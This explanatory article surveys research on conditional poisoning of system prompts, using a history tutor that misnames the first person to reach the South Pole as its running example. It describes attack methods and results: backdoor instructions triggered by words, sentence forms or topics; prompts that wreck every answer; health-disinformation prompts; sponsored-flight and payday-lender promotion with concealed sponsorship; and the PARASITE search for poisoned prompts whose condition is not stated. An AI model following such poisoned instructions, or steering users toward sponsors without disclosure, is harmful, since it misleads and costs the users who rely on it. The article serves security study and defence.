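# Conditional poisoning of system prompts and the risks of prompt marketplaces

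## System prompts, how they are shared, and what it means to poison one

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a language model receives before a conversation begins. It sets the model's role and rules in a product, including the product's purpose, the tone to take, the subjects to avoid, and the tools available. The operator, the person or company that deploys the model, chooses this text. Users of the product usually never see it. Operators can write their own system prompts or take a ready-made one from a prompt marketplace, a site or library where people share or sell prompts and assistants.

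Conditional system-prompt poisoning means writing or altering a system prompt so that the model answers a few chosen questions incorrectly and behaves normally otherwise. Suppose a school downloads a prompt called "history tutor" and builds a study aid on it. The tutor explains the causes of the First World War well, gets its dates right and adjusts to the pupil's level. But when a pupil asks who first reached the South Pole, it names Robert Falcon Scott instead of Roald Amundsen, who arrived about a month earlier. Pham and Le (2026), in *PARASITE*, use a history tutor as their example of a plausible disguise, but they worry about more serious questions, such as who won the 2020 American election or whether COVID vaccines are safe.

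### Where the prompt sits and why it carries weight

Software sends requests to a commercial model and receives its replies through an interface called an API. A sample request in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, has a one-sentence system prompt that gives the model the role of a coding assistant specialising in Python. The user's question, about sorting a list, goes in a separate field. The system prompt field can also hold longer prompts. Most of what system prompts contain is routine. For example, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes an instruction from Anthropic's prompt for its model Claude Opus 4.5 to leave out bullet points, headers and bold type if a person asks for minimal formatting.

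The system prompt normally comes before every message in a conversation and stays there as the conversation grows, so one altered sentence in it can affect every answer the product gives. Companies use different names for this slot. OpenAI reserves the word "system" for messages that OpenAI itself adds, and the operator's text goes in a "developer" message. Anthropic and Google have a system field for the operator's text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a paper on the software that surrounds language models, reduces these formats to a common order, with system prompts and developer instructions at the top, user messages below them, and tool output at the bottom.

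Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models often gave a system prompt no more priority than text from a stranger. For example, an email assistant might open a message that tells it to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, and comply. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs with the full privileges of the operating system. To correct it, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on artificial conversations in which instructions from different levels either agreed or conflicted. If the operator has set up a bot to sell cars and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the instructions are compatible and the model should follow both. When the user's text contradicted the operator's, the model learned to ignore the user's instruction, or to refuse if it could not continue. The retrained model resisted attacks much better, including some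 kinds missing from its training data, but it also refused some harmless requests.

Developers have since written this ranking into their published rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, Claude treats system messages as coming from the operator and user messages as coming from the end user, and follows the system message if the two conflict. Models are trained to follow this ranking but sometimes fail to. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models gave too much weight to the user's request, and OpenAI conceded in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not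 yet fully match its rules.

These measures protect the operator from users and outsiders, but they assume that the operator's own text can be trusted. Wallace and colleagues distinguish the builder of an application, who supplies its instructions, from third parties, whose text comes in through web searches and tools and ranks lowest. A downloaded prompt is also third-party text, but once the operator pastes it into the system prompt, the model gives it the builder's authority. Other things being equal, a model that follows the hierarchy more faithfully should therefore also follow a poisoned tutor prompt more faithfully. Anthropic partly counters this by training Claude to resist instructions that appear to work against the user, even when they have system-level authority, though this helps most when the instruction looks hostile.

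### From author to user

Pham and Le describe an attacker who uploads a prompt, a platform that hosts it, and a victim who downloads it. In the school's case, an operator stands between the platform and the person who gets the wrong answer, so there are four parties, and each sees something different.

The author writes the tutor prompt, tries it on a model and uploads it. This requires only black-box access, the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs without seeing its weights (the internal numbers set during training). The author knows the target question, which the tutor is meant to get wrong, in all its paraphrases. He cannot control what pupils ask, so he has to wait for one of them to ask about the South Pole.

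The marketplace can read the full text of the prompt. Pham and Le give as examples FlowGPT, a site for sharing prompts, and Hugging Face, a hub for models and data. They allow that a platform may run automatic filters, such as a perplexity check, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable. This catches gibberish but not fluent instructions. The platform can also run the tutor and grade its answers, but it doesn't know which questions the poisoned prompt targets. A reviewer could ask the tutor a hundred history questions without asking one about the South Pole.

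The school, as operator, can read the prompt before using it, but how much that helps depends on the kind of poison. Some poisoned prompts have a stated condition, a sentence describing when the model should misbehave, which a careful reader would find. Others have an unstated condition. The attacker has used automated search to find a wording that produces the wrong answer without mentioning the target, so a reader sees only instructions for a history tutor, perhaps slightly clumsy ones.

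The pupil sees only his own questions and the tutor's replies, and OpenAI notes that users may not know that developer messages exist. Language models also make ordinary mistakes, so a pupil who notices the error about Scott has little reason to suspect the prompt. The victim is slightly better off in Pham and Le's scenario, because the person who downloads the prompt also asks the questions and can open the file and read it.

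A hosted assistant is a shared assistant that people can use without seeing its system prompt, such as the custom GPTs that people build and share inside ChatGPT. OpenAI counts the maker of a custom GPT as a developer, which places the maker's instructions above the user's. Because the maker is both author and operator, there is no independent operator who might read the prompt before deploying it, and only the hosting company is left to inspect it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) goes further and assumes that even the deployer of a model cannot read the system prompt. That assumption is reasonable for a business that bought a finished assistant, but strong for one that wrote or downloaded its own prompt.

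Wallace and colleagues wrote that it is easy to get a model to repeat its system prompt, even when the operator has told it not to. They treated this as an attack because the prompt may contain business logic or passwords, and they trained their model to refuse explicit requests for it while still answering simple questions, such as whether it has a browser. This defence makes sense for an honest operator, but it also stops a suspicious user from finding out what a dishonest one has written. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts, as Lawfare points out, but these don't show a user what another operator has written for the same model.

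### Two definitions of poisoning

Li, Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, offer the wider definition. Write $s^t$ for the original system prompt, $s^p$ for the poisoned one, and $f_M(s, x)$ for the output of model $M$ when the system prompt is $s$ and the user's input is $x$. An attack is system prompt poisoning if

$$\exists\, s^p, \mathbb{X} \ \text{ such that } \ \forall x_i \in \mathbb{X}, \quad f_M(s^p, x_i) \neq f_M(s^t, x_i)$$

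where $\mathbb{X}$ is any set of user inputs with at least one member. Put plainly, there must be some inputs to which the model responds differently once the prompt has changed.

Almost any edit meets this condition. If the school adds a line asking for British spelling, some of the tutor's replies will change, and under this definition the school has poisoned its own prompt. The definition doesn't require error, harm or intent. Since many models vary their wording from one run to the next, even an untouched prompt might qualify on a literal reading. Li and colleagues clearly mean something narrower, because the attacker in their threat model wants to corrupt all of a model's outputs. They therefore regard an attack as more serious the larger $\mathbb{X}$ is. That measure suits sabotage but works poorly for the history tutor, which stays in use because its $\mathbb{X}$ contains only one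 question and its paraphrases. The definition also requires a clean original for comparison, and none exists if the attacker wrote the tutor prompt from scratch.

Pham and Le start from answers instead. Their target set $Q_t$ pairs each target question $x_t$ with the false answer $y_{adv}$ that the attacker wants. Their benign set $Q_b$ pairs each benign question $x_b$, one that the attacker wants answered as usual, with its true answer $y_{true}$. No question belongs to both sets. For a system prompt $p$ and a model $f$ they define two losses:

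$$L_{\text{target}}(p) = -\frac{1}{|Q_t|} \sum_{Q_t} \log P_f(y_{adv} \mid x_t, p)$$

$$L_{\text{benign}}(p) = -\frac{1}{|Q_b|} \sum_{Q_b} \log P_f(y_{true} \mid x_b, p)$$

$P_f$ is the probability that the model gives the answer. Dividing each sum by the number of pairs in its set, $|Q_t|$ or $|Q_b|$, gives an average. The negative logarithm is a penalty that grows as the probability falls. The penalty is about 0.1 if the tutor names Scott with probability 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The attacker looks for the prompt with the smallest sum of the two losses, so that the tutor reliably gets the South Pole wrong and the rest right. Pham and Le also require that the prompt not resemble the target question and that it read as fluent language.

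Under these two requirements, the line about British spelling is no longer poisoning, because it produces no false answer. A prompt that ruins every answer is also excluded, because its benign loss would be high, although it fits Li and colleagues' definition and is close to what they set out to build. The standard of comparison is the truth, so it does not matter that there is no clean original.

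A sum of two losses can rank one prompt above another, but it doesn't set a threshold at which an attack stops being conditional. If a tutor misplaces Amundsen and also gets somewhat worse at history in general, whether it has met the second requirement is a matter of judgement. The benign set is also only a sample, so a tutor could do well on all of it and still incorrectly answer questions close to the target, such as who led the Norwegian expedition of 1911.

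### Neighbouring attacks

In a prompt injection, hostile text reaches the model through a channel with lower priority than the system prompt. A user types it or, in the indirect form, the model retrieves it in a web page or document. The instruction hierarchy is meant to stop this kind of attack. Li and colleagues add that an injected message affects a single output, while a poisoned system prompt affects every conversation that follows.

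Jailbreaking is an attempt to get a model past its safety training to produce something it would otherwise refuse, such as a phishing email. In a jailbreak the person typing is the attacker, but the tutor's user is the victim, and neither his question nor the reply contains anything that a filter for dangerous content is designed to catch.

Backdoors in a model's weights look most like conditional poisoning from the outside. The attacker trains the model to produce a chosen output when a trigger appears in the input. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes the model's behaviour on clean input as unchanged. A trigger can be a rare word, a sentence form or a whole topic. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with models trained on poisoned data to slant their answers whenever a subject such as a particular politician comes up. A user could hardly tell such a model from one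 with a poisoned prompt. The operator could, at least in principle, by replacing the prompt, which would remove a fault in the prompt but not one in the weights.

SHIP, the attack in Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), *System Prompt Hijacking via Permutation Triggers in LLM Supply Chains*, shows how different a model backdoor can be from a poisoned system prompt. A dishonest model provider trains the model to respond to a trigger made of several words in a fixed order. An unsuspecting company builds a service on that model, such as a mathematics tutor, with a system prompt that confines it to mathematics. When a malicious user who has bought the trigger includes the words in a question, the model disregards the system prompt. The system prompt is the safeguard that SHIP defeats, and the user is an accomplice. The terms overlap in the literature, though, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against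 LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* classes poisoned system prompts as "prompt-induced backdoor attacks".

### Two measures

Researchers mostly report how well these attacks work with one of two numbers. The F1 score, which Pham and Le use, runs from 0 to 100 and measures the overlap in words between a model's answer and a reference answer. Let the reference be "Roald Amundsen" and the tutor's answer "Roald Amundsen of Norway". Two of the answer's four words are in the reference, so its precision is 0.5. Both of the reference's words are in the answer, so its recall is 1. F1 combines them:

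$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

or 67 on the scale of 100. "Robert Falcon Scott" scores 0. The measure is blind to meaning, and "not Roald Amundsen" would score 80.

Pham and Le score answers to target questions against two different references, so a reader has to check which one a result uses. In one kind of test they compare the answers with the truth, and a low score means that the attack worked. In the other they compare them with the attacker's chosen falsehood, and a high score means that it worked. In the first kind they also subtract the target score from the benign score, so a tutor that scores 70 on benign questions and 30 on target questions has a gap of 40. A tutor that scores 45 and 5 has the same gap, but few schools would keep it because it does so poorly on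 benign questions.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. If the tutor is asked the South Pole question in 50 different phrasings and names Scott in 45 of them, the rate is 90%. Because this rate covers only triggered inputs, studies of backdoors pair it with clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model answers correctly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models that answer questions about capital cities correctly unless a secret phrase precedes the question, in which case they agree with whatever wrong city the user has suggested. A working backdoor of this kind has a success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy at about 0.88, where it stood before. Since models make mistakes even without a backdoor, clean accuracy under a poisoned prompt means little without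 the same model's score under a clean one.

The two measures can also conflict on a single reply. If the tutor answers the South Pole question with "I do not know", its F1 against the true answer is 0, the same as if it had named Scott, but the attack counts as a failure in the attack success rate.

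## Experiments with prompts that state their condition in words

A condition stated in words is the simplest kind of poison to write. In the history tutor's prompt, it would be one sentence about the South Pole. Writing it takes no technical skill, so the open questions are whether a model will follow the added instruction and whether it will still do its ordinary work well.

### Words and sentence forms as triggers

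Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, ran an early and broad set of tests on models that are now old. In their scenario, an attacker builds a hosted assistant, keeps its instructions secret, and lets another company connect it to an application. The assistant sorts texts into categories, such as product reviews by type of product. The attacker adds an instruction to give a fixed label, the target label, to any text with a certain feature. This feature was a meaningless word at the start of the text in some tests, an opening subordinate clause (as in "Although it rained, we went out") in others, and the topic of the text in a third set.

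The researchers tried these prompts on six models: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. They used five public collections of texts. SST-2 contains sentences with positive or negative sentiment, and SMS contains phone messages that are spam or legitimate. AG News covers four news topics, Amazon six kinds of product, and DBPedia fourteen kinds of encyclopedia subject, such as villages and films.

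An attack success rate has to be read against the chance level, the rate at which a model would hit the target label by guessing. With two labels that is 50%, so a success rate of 60% would be a poor result on SMS but a strong one on DBPedia. These are GPT-4's results in per cent, with ranges where the outcome varied with the target label:

| Texts | Chance level | Clean accuracy, honest prompt | Clean accuracy, word trigger | Attack success, word trigger | Clean accuracy, sentence form | Attack success, sentence form |
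|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50 | 96.0 | 96.0–96.1 | 100 | 89.5–91.9 | 95.1–98.4 |
| SMS | 50 | 97.3 | 94.0–95.8 | 100 | 91.5–96.0 | 92.8–99.5 |
| AG News | 25 | 95.8 | 93.5–94.8 | 100 | 93.5–94.8 | 98.8–99.5 |
| Amazon | 16.7 | 88.3 | 88.2–89.2 | 96.6–99.5 | 88.3–89.1 | 91.2–91.6 |
| DBPedia | 7.1 | 92.6 | 92.1–92.4 | 99.9–100 | 91.9–92.7 | 85.1–91.9 |

GPT-4 gave the attacker's label to almost every text with the trigger word, and its accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 3.3 points. Its accuracy on SST-2 and SMS fell further when the trigger was a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause. Some of that loss may come from ordinary texts that happen to contain such a sentence and so set off the trigger.

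Smaller models followed the poisoned instructions less often. With the sentence form on DBPedia, Llama 2 reached only 38.1% to 59.0%, still far above chance. With the trigger word on Amazon reviews, Mixtral reached 29.3% for one target label, against a chance level of 16.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The results are consistent with this, but the six models come from four developers and differ in much besides capability.

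The researchers also describe the effect on ordinary accuracy as negligible, which is fair for GPT-4 but not for Claude 3 Haiku. When the target label was spam, Claude's accuracy on clean phone messages fell from 94.3% to 83.5% with the word trigger and to 75.5% with the sentence form. An operator who had an unpoisoned prompt for comparison could have noticed the drop.

Sorting texts is very different from answering a pupil's question, so the team added three tasks with freer output. The trigger word was meant to make the model refuse to translate or summarise, and to make it answer mathematics problems with a preset number. GPT-4 complied in 100% of translation and summarising cases and 94.0% of mathematics cases, while its accuracy on mathematics problems without the trigger stayed at about 95%. Mixtral gave the preset number only 8.5% of the time. The researchers also took the published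 instructions of a real writing assistant from OpenAI's GPT Store and added a backdoor to a private copy. The copy refused 85% of requests containing the trigger, and its other summaries scored almost the same as before.

Another comparison shows that the attack depends on the backdoor instruction more than on poisoned samples. System prompts often contain a few sample questions with answers for the model to imitate. Zhang and colleagues removed the backdoor instruction and left only the samples, two of them poisoned and two honest. On SST-2, attack success was then between 39.5% and 53.0% for all six models, which is no better than chance. With the instruction and honest samples, it was between 89.5% and 100%. Combining the instruction with poisoned samples often lowered the success rate. On Amazon reviews, two poisoned samples among eight cut GPT-3.5's rate from 99.2% to 47.8%.

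Prompt length mattered only for the weaker models. When the surrounding prompt grew from 61 words to 1,084, Llama 2's success rate on SST-2 dropped from 96.7% to 48.3%, roughly chance. GPT-4 stayed at 100% and Claude 3 Haiku at 99.3%.

### Topics as triggers

A backdoor triggered by a meaningless word works only if the attacker can add the word to the input or get someone else to add it. A backdoor triggered by a topic doesn't require this, because people raise the topic for their own reasons. A pupil who asks about the South Pole sets off the poisoned history tutor, and the question looks like any other.

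Zhang and colleagues therefore left the texts unaltered in their topic tests. The assistant now had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the added instruction fixed the verdict for texts on one topic, such as world news. The prompt also required the model to name each text's topic before judging its sentiment, which presumably made the condition easier to apply. With two possible verdicts, the chance level was 50% throughout. The team left out SST-2, which has sentiment labels but no topics.

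On AG News, GPT-4 gave the answer the attacker wanted on 93.0% to 100% of texts about the targeted topic. Its accuracy on other topics was 95.7% to 98.3%, compared with 98.3% under an unpoisoned prompt. On DBPedia, the attack succeeded on 94.0% to 100% of targeted texts, and accuracy on the rest was 87.5% to 90.6%, compared with 89.5% under an unpoisoned prompt. On Amazon reviews, the attack succeeded on at least 99.5% of targeted texts, and accuracy on the rest was 96.2% to 98.1%, compared with 98.1% under an unpoisoned prompt.

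The results for phone messages were more mixed. When the chosen topic was spam, the attack on GPT-4 succeeded about 96% of the time. When it was legitimate messages, the success rate was 58.5% for a negative verdict and 69.0% for a positive one. Positive and negative texts were equally common in the test set, so about half the messages would have received the attacker's verdict anyway, and a rate of 58.5% means that the instruction changed roughly one in six of the rest. The researchers attribute this to models being poor at detecting spam, but GPT-4 was 97.3% accurate when it only had to separate spam from legitimate messages. A more likely explanation is that "legitimate" is hardly a topic.

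These topics are broad and easy to tell apart. World news makes up a quarter of the AG News test set, whereas students may ask a history tutor about the South Pole only once a term. A question about Amundsen's ship is also much closer to a question about who reached the Pole first than a sports report is to world news. The tests are good evidence that a model can apply a stated condition to a topic, but weaker evidence that it would answer closely related questions normally.

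More recent work with stated conditions has mostly returned to triggers that the attacker supplies. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* uses a writing style, such as biblical prose, as the trigger. The attacker sends an email or support ticket in that style to a company whose assistant reads incoming messages. The assistant then adds the attacker's text, such as a link to a website, to its summary or reply. A system prompt that described the biblical style reached a 90.0% success rate on GPT-4. This attacker can choose when to trigger the attack but must keep sending messages, whereas the author of the history tutor has nothing more to do after uploading it.

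### Prompts that spoil every answer

Li and colleagues dropped the condition altogether and tried to make models fail at everything. They used 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and the programming exercises in HumanEval. Their bluntest method added an instruction that contradicted the task. The following are the percentages of correct answers when each request reached the model separately through the API, with the poisoned text in the system field:

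| Model | MATH, honest prompt | MATH, poisoned | HumanEval, honest prompt | HumanEval, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2 | 0.8 | 95.7 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 89.6 | 25.2 | 89.0 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.4 | 3.0 | 97.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.4 | 37.4 | 90.2 | 16.5 |

An operator would quickly notice damage of this size and soon drop the product. At 0.8% accuracy, someone who tried ten problems on the poisoned Gemini would get ten wrong answers about 92% of the time. Even GPT-4o-mini, which held up best in mathematics, would get about four of the ten right where the operator expected seven or eight. The experiment still shows how much authority the system prompt has, because the models mostly followed it even though the users' requests were clear and harmless.

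Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their mathematics scores fell much further than those of the other models. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are more likely to follow malicious logic in the system prompt, while other models give more weight to the user's immediate request. Comparing GPT-5 mini with GPT-4o-mini can't test this well because they differ in much more than reasoning, but the researchers also ran Gemini with its thinking switched on and off. It lost 92.4 points in mathematics with thinking on and 64.4 with it off. This is good evidence that the reasoning step makes the attack more effective, at least in this model, although the gap in programming was much smaller.

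The reason for this is less clear. The paper also suggests that the abstract nature of mathematics leaves models open to subtle logical fallacies, but the blunt instruction contained no fallacies and did as much damage to Gemini as any other method. A simpler explanation is that a model with time to think is better at understanding and following its instructions, which would fit the results with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku above. Accuracy scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations, since both predict wrong answers.

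The other two methods corrupted the examples in the system prompt. One used sample questions with wrong answers. The other used worked examples with faulty reasoning, such as treating the digits after a decimal point as whole numbers and concluding that 7.18 is larger than 7.8. The faulty reasoning lowered accuracy in mathematics to 1.8% for Gemini and 39.2% for GPT-4o-mini, close to the effect of the blunt instruction. When a user asked Gemini to think step by step, its accuracy under this method was 2.4%. The researchers explain that the request called for a chain of reasoning, and the attacker's examples were the only ones Gemini had to follow.

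Poisoned examples had almost no effect in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but the task there was harder. The model had to infer from two poisoned examples that a particular word called for a particular label, while two unpoisoned examples contradicted that rule. Li and colleagues' attack only required the model to learn a general way of being wrong. One of their illustrations also tells the model to follow the pattern of the examples, so the attack isn't entirely free of instructions.

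Li and colleagues measured accuracy in mathematics after 100, 300 and 500 turns of conversation, by which point the accumulated honest exchanges might have weakened a poisoned prompt. The two reasoning models mostly stayed below 15%. The others recovered a little, particularly when the instructions were not in a marked system field, but remained well below their normal accuracy. All these prompts were unconditional, so the poison applied in every turn. A poisoned history tutor might go through hundreds of turns before anyone mentioned the South Pole, and the experiment did not test whether the condition would still work by then.

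### Operators who mislead or sell

Both sets of experiments used academic exercises, in which a wrong label harms nobody. Safety training might make a model more reluctant to follow an instruction that would hurt the user. Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, tested this with health questions. According to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious False Health Information*, they used the APIs of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta. A system-level instruction told each model to answer incorrectly in an authoritative, scientific tone. Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) reports that the false answers included invented citations attributed to real medical journals. In a University of South Australia release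 (2025), one of the researchers said that some models had partly resisted, which he took as proof that effective safeguards are technically possible.

Consumer products can do better. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* found that Claude and ChatGPT refused every attempt to elicit health disinformation, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses. But these products run under their own companies' instructions and moderation, so the results are weak evidence of how the same models respond when a hostile operator writes the system prompt.

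Prompting a model to sell creates a milder conflict, and operators have an obvious motive to do it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of a booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not order it to. When a user asked for a flight, the model had two options, and the sponsored one was nearly twice as expensive. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference.

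In a second experiment, the user asked the assistant to book a specific airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 with reasoning mentioned the sponsored alternative in about 94% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in every trial. For Claude Opus 4.5, the paper reports 28% to 50% in its text but 56% to 90% in its table. No model made a detectable false statement about either flight, but models that mentioned the sponsored flight failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. This rate was 81% to 99% for GPT-5.1 and at least 95% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude almost never praised the sponsored flight above the user's choice and never hid its price, so its training to resist instructions that work against the user may have helped with some kinds of slant but not others.

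An F1 score or a fact-check would not detect this poisoning, because both compare an answer with the truth, and each sentence in these replies would have passed. The user lost money because of what the assistant recommended and what it omitted. The models' recommendations also depended on a condition that the system prompt did not state. They recommended the sponsored flight to apparently wealthy users 64.1% of the time and to poorer ones 48.6% of the time.

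Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the work with ten open-weight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, with a range from 17% to 81%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the company's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80.

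In the most worrying test by Maier's team, the system prompt told a general assistant to promote three sponsors, all payday lenders, and a user described his money problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were counted as promoting the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. The team counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", which would include a warning against one. They put this error below 2% after reading 30 replies, but even if all 30 were genuine promotions, the true error could be close to 10%. The rates would still be high after a correction of that size, though GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o may not have promoted the lenders in every trial. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory loan 71% of the time.

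The choice of judge matters more for the flight results. Both teams had another language model classify the replies. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three different judges, the share that recommended the sponsored flight was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. Two judges found concealed sponsorship in about a third of replies, and the other found it in only 5%. Differences of a few percentage points between models therefore mean little, and the disclosure figures are the least certain. The best-known models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

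Operators are entitled to advertise, and a recommendation of a sponsor's flight is not a false answer in Pham and Le's sense. But if a mild suggestion can make half of a model's recommendations go against the user's interests, an attacker who wants a slanted answer on one topic has little need for clever wording.

### Whether anyone would read the sentence

All these attacks worked because the models followed instructions, which is what operators pay for. The attackers did not alter the weights or search for unusual wording. The weakness is therefore hard to train away without making models less useful to honest operators, who routinely write conditional instructions. For example, a shop may tell its assistant to send every question about refunds to a human, which has the same form as a poisoned instruction.

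An attacker who states the condition in words risks having someone read it. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a hosted assistant, which only the platform can inspect. They argue that human review is unworkable because people had made more than three million custom GPTs. But if each prompt had 357 words, the middle length in their tests, and each reviewer read 250 words a minute, 36 people could read them all in a working year. The experiment measured only how models responded to the prompts, so it does not show whether reviewers would spot one bad sentence.

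A downloaded prompt has no such protection. A sentence about the South Pole would look odd in the history tutor's file, among instructions on tone and reading level. If the school read the prompt and deleted it, the attack would fail, even with a success rate of 100% on GPT-4.

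## Experiments with prompts whose condition is not stated

Reading the prompt protects the school only if a sentence in it states the condition. In *CAIN*, Pham and Le (2025) tried to produce prompts that have no such sentence but still make a model answer one chosen question wrongly. *CAIN*, subtitled "Hijacking LLM-Humans Conversations via Malicious System Prompts", was the first version of their paper. They renamed it *SPECTRE* in January 2026, and the ACL, a large conference on language technology, published it as *PARASITE* in July 2026. The method and the main figures changed little between versions.

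A system prompt can make a language model wrongly answer a question that the prompt doesn't mention, because every word in the prompt slightly shifts the probabilities of the model's possible answers. Suppose a model with an ordinary tutor prompt, asked who first reached the South Pole, gives Amundsen a probability of 0.6 and Scott 0.3. A seemingly irrelevant change of wording might reverse the two. Nobody can predict which wording will do this, so the attacker has a program try many and keep the ones that help. He doesn't need to know why a wording works, and a reader of the finished prompt has no way to tell.

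### The joint objective

PARASITE combines the two losses defined earlier, one for target questions and one for benign questions, and looks for

$$p^* = \arg\min_p \left[ L_{\text{target}}(p) + L_{\text{benign}}(p) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{sim}(p, x_t) \leq \alpha$$

The best prompt $p^*$ has the smallest sum of the two losses among prompts whose closeness in meaning to the target question, measured by the function sim, is at most $\alpha$. Pham and Le did not enforce this limit during the search because the prompts they obtained rarely revealed the target question.

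This form suits an attacker with a particular falsehood in mind. In the form that the researchers call untargeted, any wrong answer will do, and another term takes the place of $L_{\text{target}}$:

$$L_{\text{any}}(p) = \frac{1}{|Q_t|} \sum_{Q_t} \log P_f(y_{true} \mid x_t, p)$$

Here $y_{true}$ is the correct answer to the target question. The logarithm has no minus sign this time, so the term gets smaller as the correct answer becomes less likely. The targeted form in *CAIN* also contained this term, so it lowered the probability of the correct answer while raising that of the chosen false one.

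Because the objective is a sum, the search can offset worse results on one goal with better results on the other, so a low joint loss doesn't by itself mean that the benign answers are still good. Cutting the probability of "Amundsen" from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers $L_{\text{any}}$ by 2.3, although few pupils would notice the difference between a tutor that is wrong 90% of the time and one that is wrong 99% of the time. That reduction would offset a fall from 0.9 to 0.09 in the probability of the right answer to every benign question. Nothing so extreme happened in the experiments.

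### What each stage of the search does

The search begins by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite whole prompts. The model receives an ordinary question-answering prompt, the prompt's scores on the target and benign questions, and an analysis of what went wrong. It writes a new version, the program scores it, and the cycle repeats. Pham and Le adapted this procedure from a tool that improves honest prompts and changed how versions are scored. Because commercial interfaces often return text without probabilities, they scored each version by its average F1 on the benign questions minus its average F1 on the target question. The rewritten prompts read like normal instructions of up to 150 words.

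The best prompt then goes through a second, much finer search. The program estimates which words most influence the joint loss, changes them slightly one at a time, and keeps a change only if the joint loss falls. The meaning of the prompt stays roughly the same, but the text gets clumsier, with odd word choices and misspellings.

This continues until the program has changed a set number of words or the attack succeeds. An attack succeeds if the model gives wrong answers to a minimum number of phrasings of the target question and still answers at least seven of the 20 benign questions correctly. Pham and Le chose 20 benign questions of which the model had originally answered ten correctly and ten incorrectly, so a prompt could lose three of the ten correct answers and still pass, which is a generous allowance for an attack meant to go unnoticed.

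### The design of the tests

The untargeted tests used TriviaQA, a public collection of quiz questions. For each open-weight model, the researchers picked 100 target questions that the model answered correctly with an ordinary hand-written prompt. They tuned a separate poisoned prompt for each target, using ten paraphrases of the question and 20 benign questions, at a cost of about $2 per prompt. They then tested each prompt on paraphrases they had not used in tuning and on 1,000 other quiz questions.

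At that price, an attacker can test each prompt before uploading it, as the researchers did, and discard the failures. Average results therefore understate the danger from an attacker who would accept any of several false claims. They are more representative for one who needs a particular question answered wrongly, though he could also run the search again.

The six open-weight models were Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3.1, and one model each from the DeepSeek, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families. They had between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers also attacked small commercial OpenAI models through the API, but used only ten target questions to limit the cost.

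In the TriviaQA results below, target F1 measures agreement with the correct answers, so a lower target score means a more successful attack. The "ordinary prompt" is the harmless hand-written one.

| Model | Benign F1, ordinary prompt | Benign F1, poisoned | Target F1, ordinary prompt | Target F1, after whole-prompt search | Target F1, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73.1 | 63.8 | 54.0 | 79.2 | 33.4 |
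| Llama 2 13B | 85.0 | 66.8 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 45.2 | 99.8 | 52.0 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 52.1 | 44.0 | 100 | 69.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7 | 50.3 | 95.5 | 53.7 | 34.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 54.8 | 49.1 | 100 | 58.2 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.2 | 71.4 | 99.3 | 94.5 | 52.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.2 | 61.0 | 99.6 | 96.6 | 69.5 |

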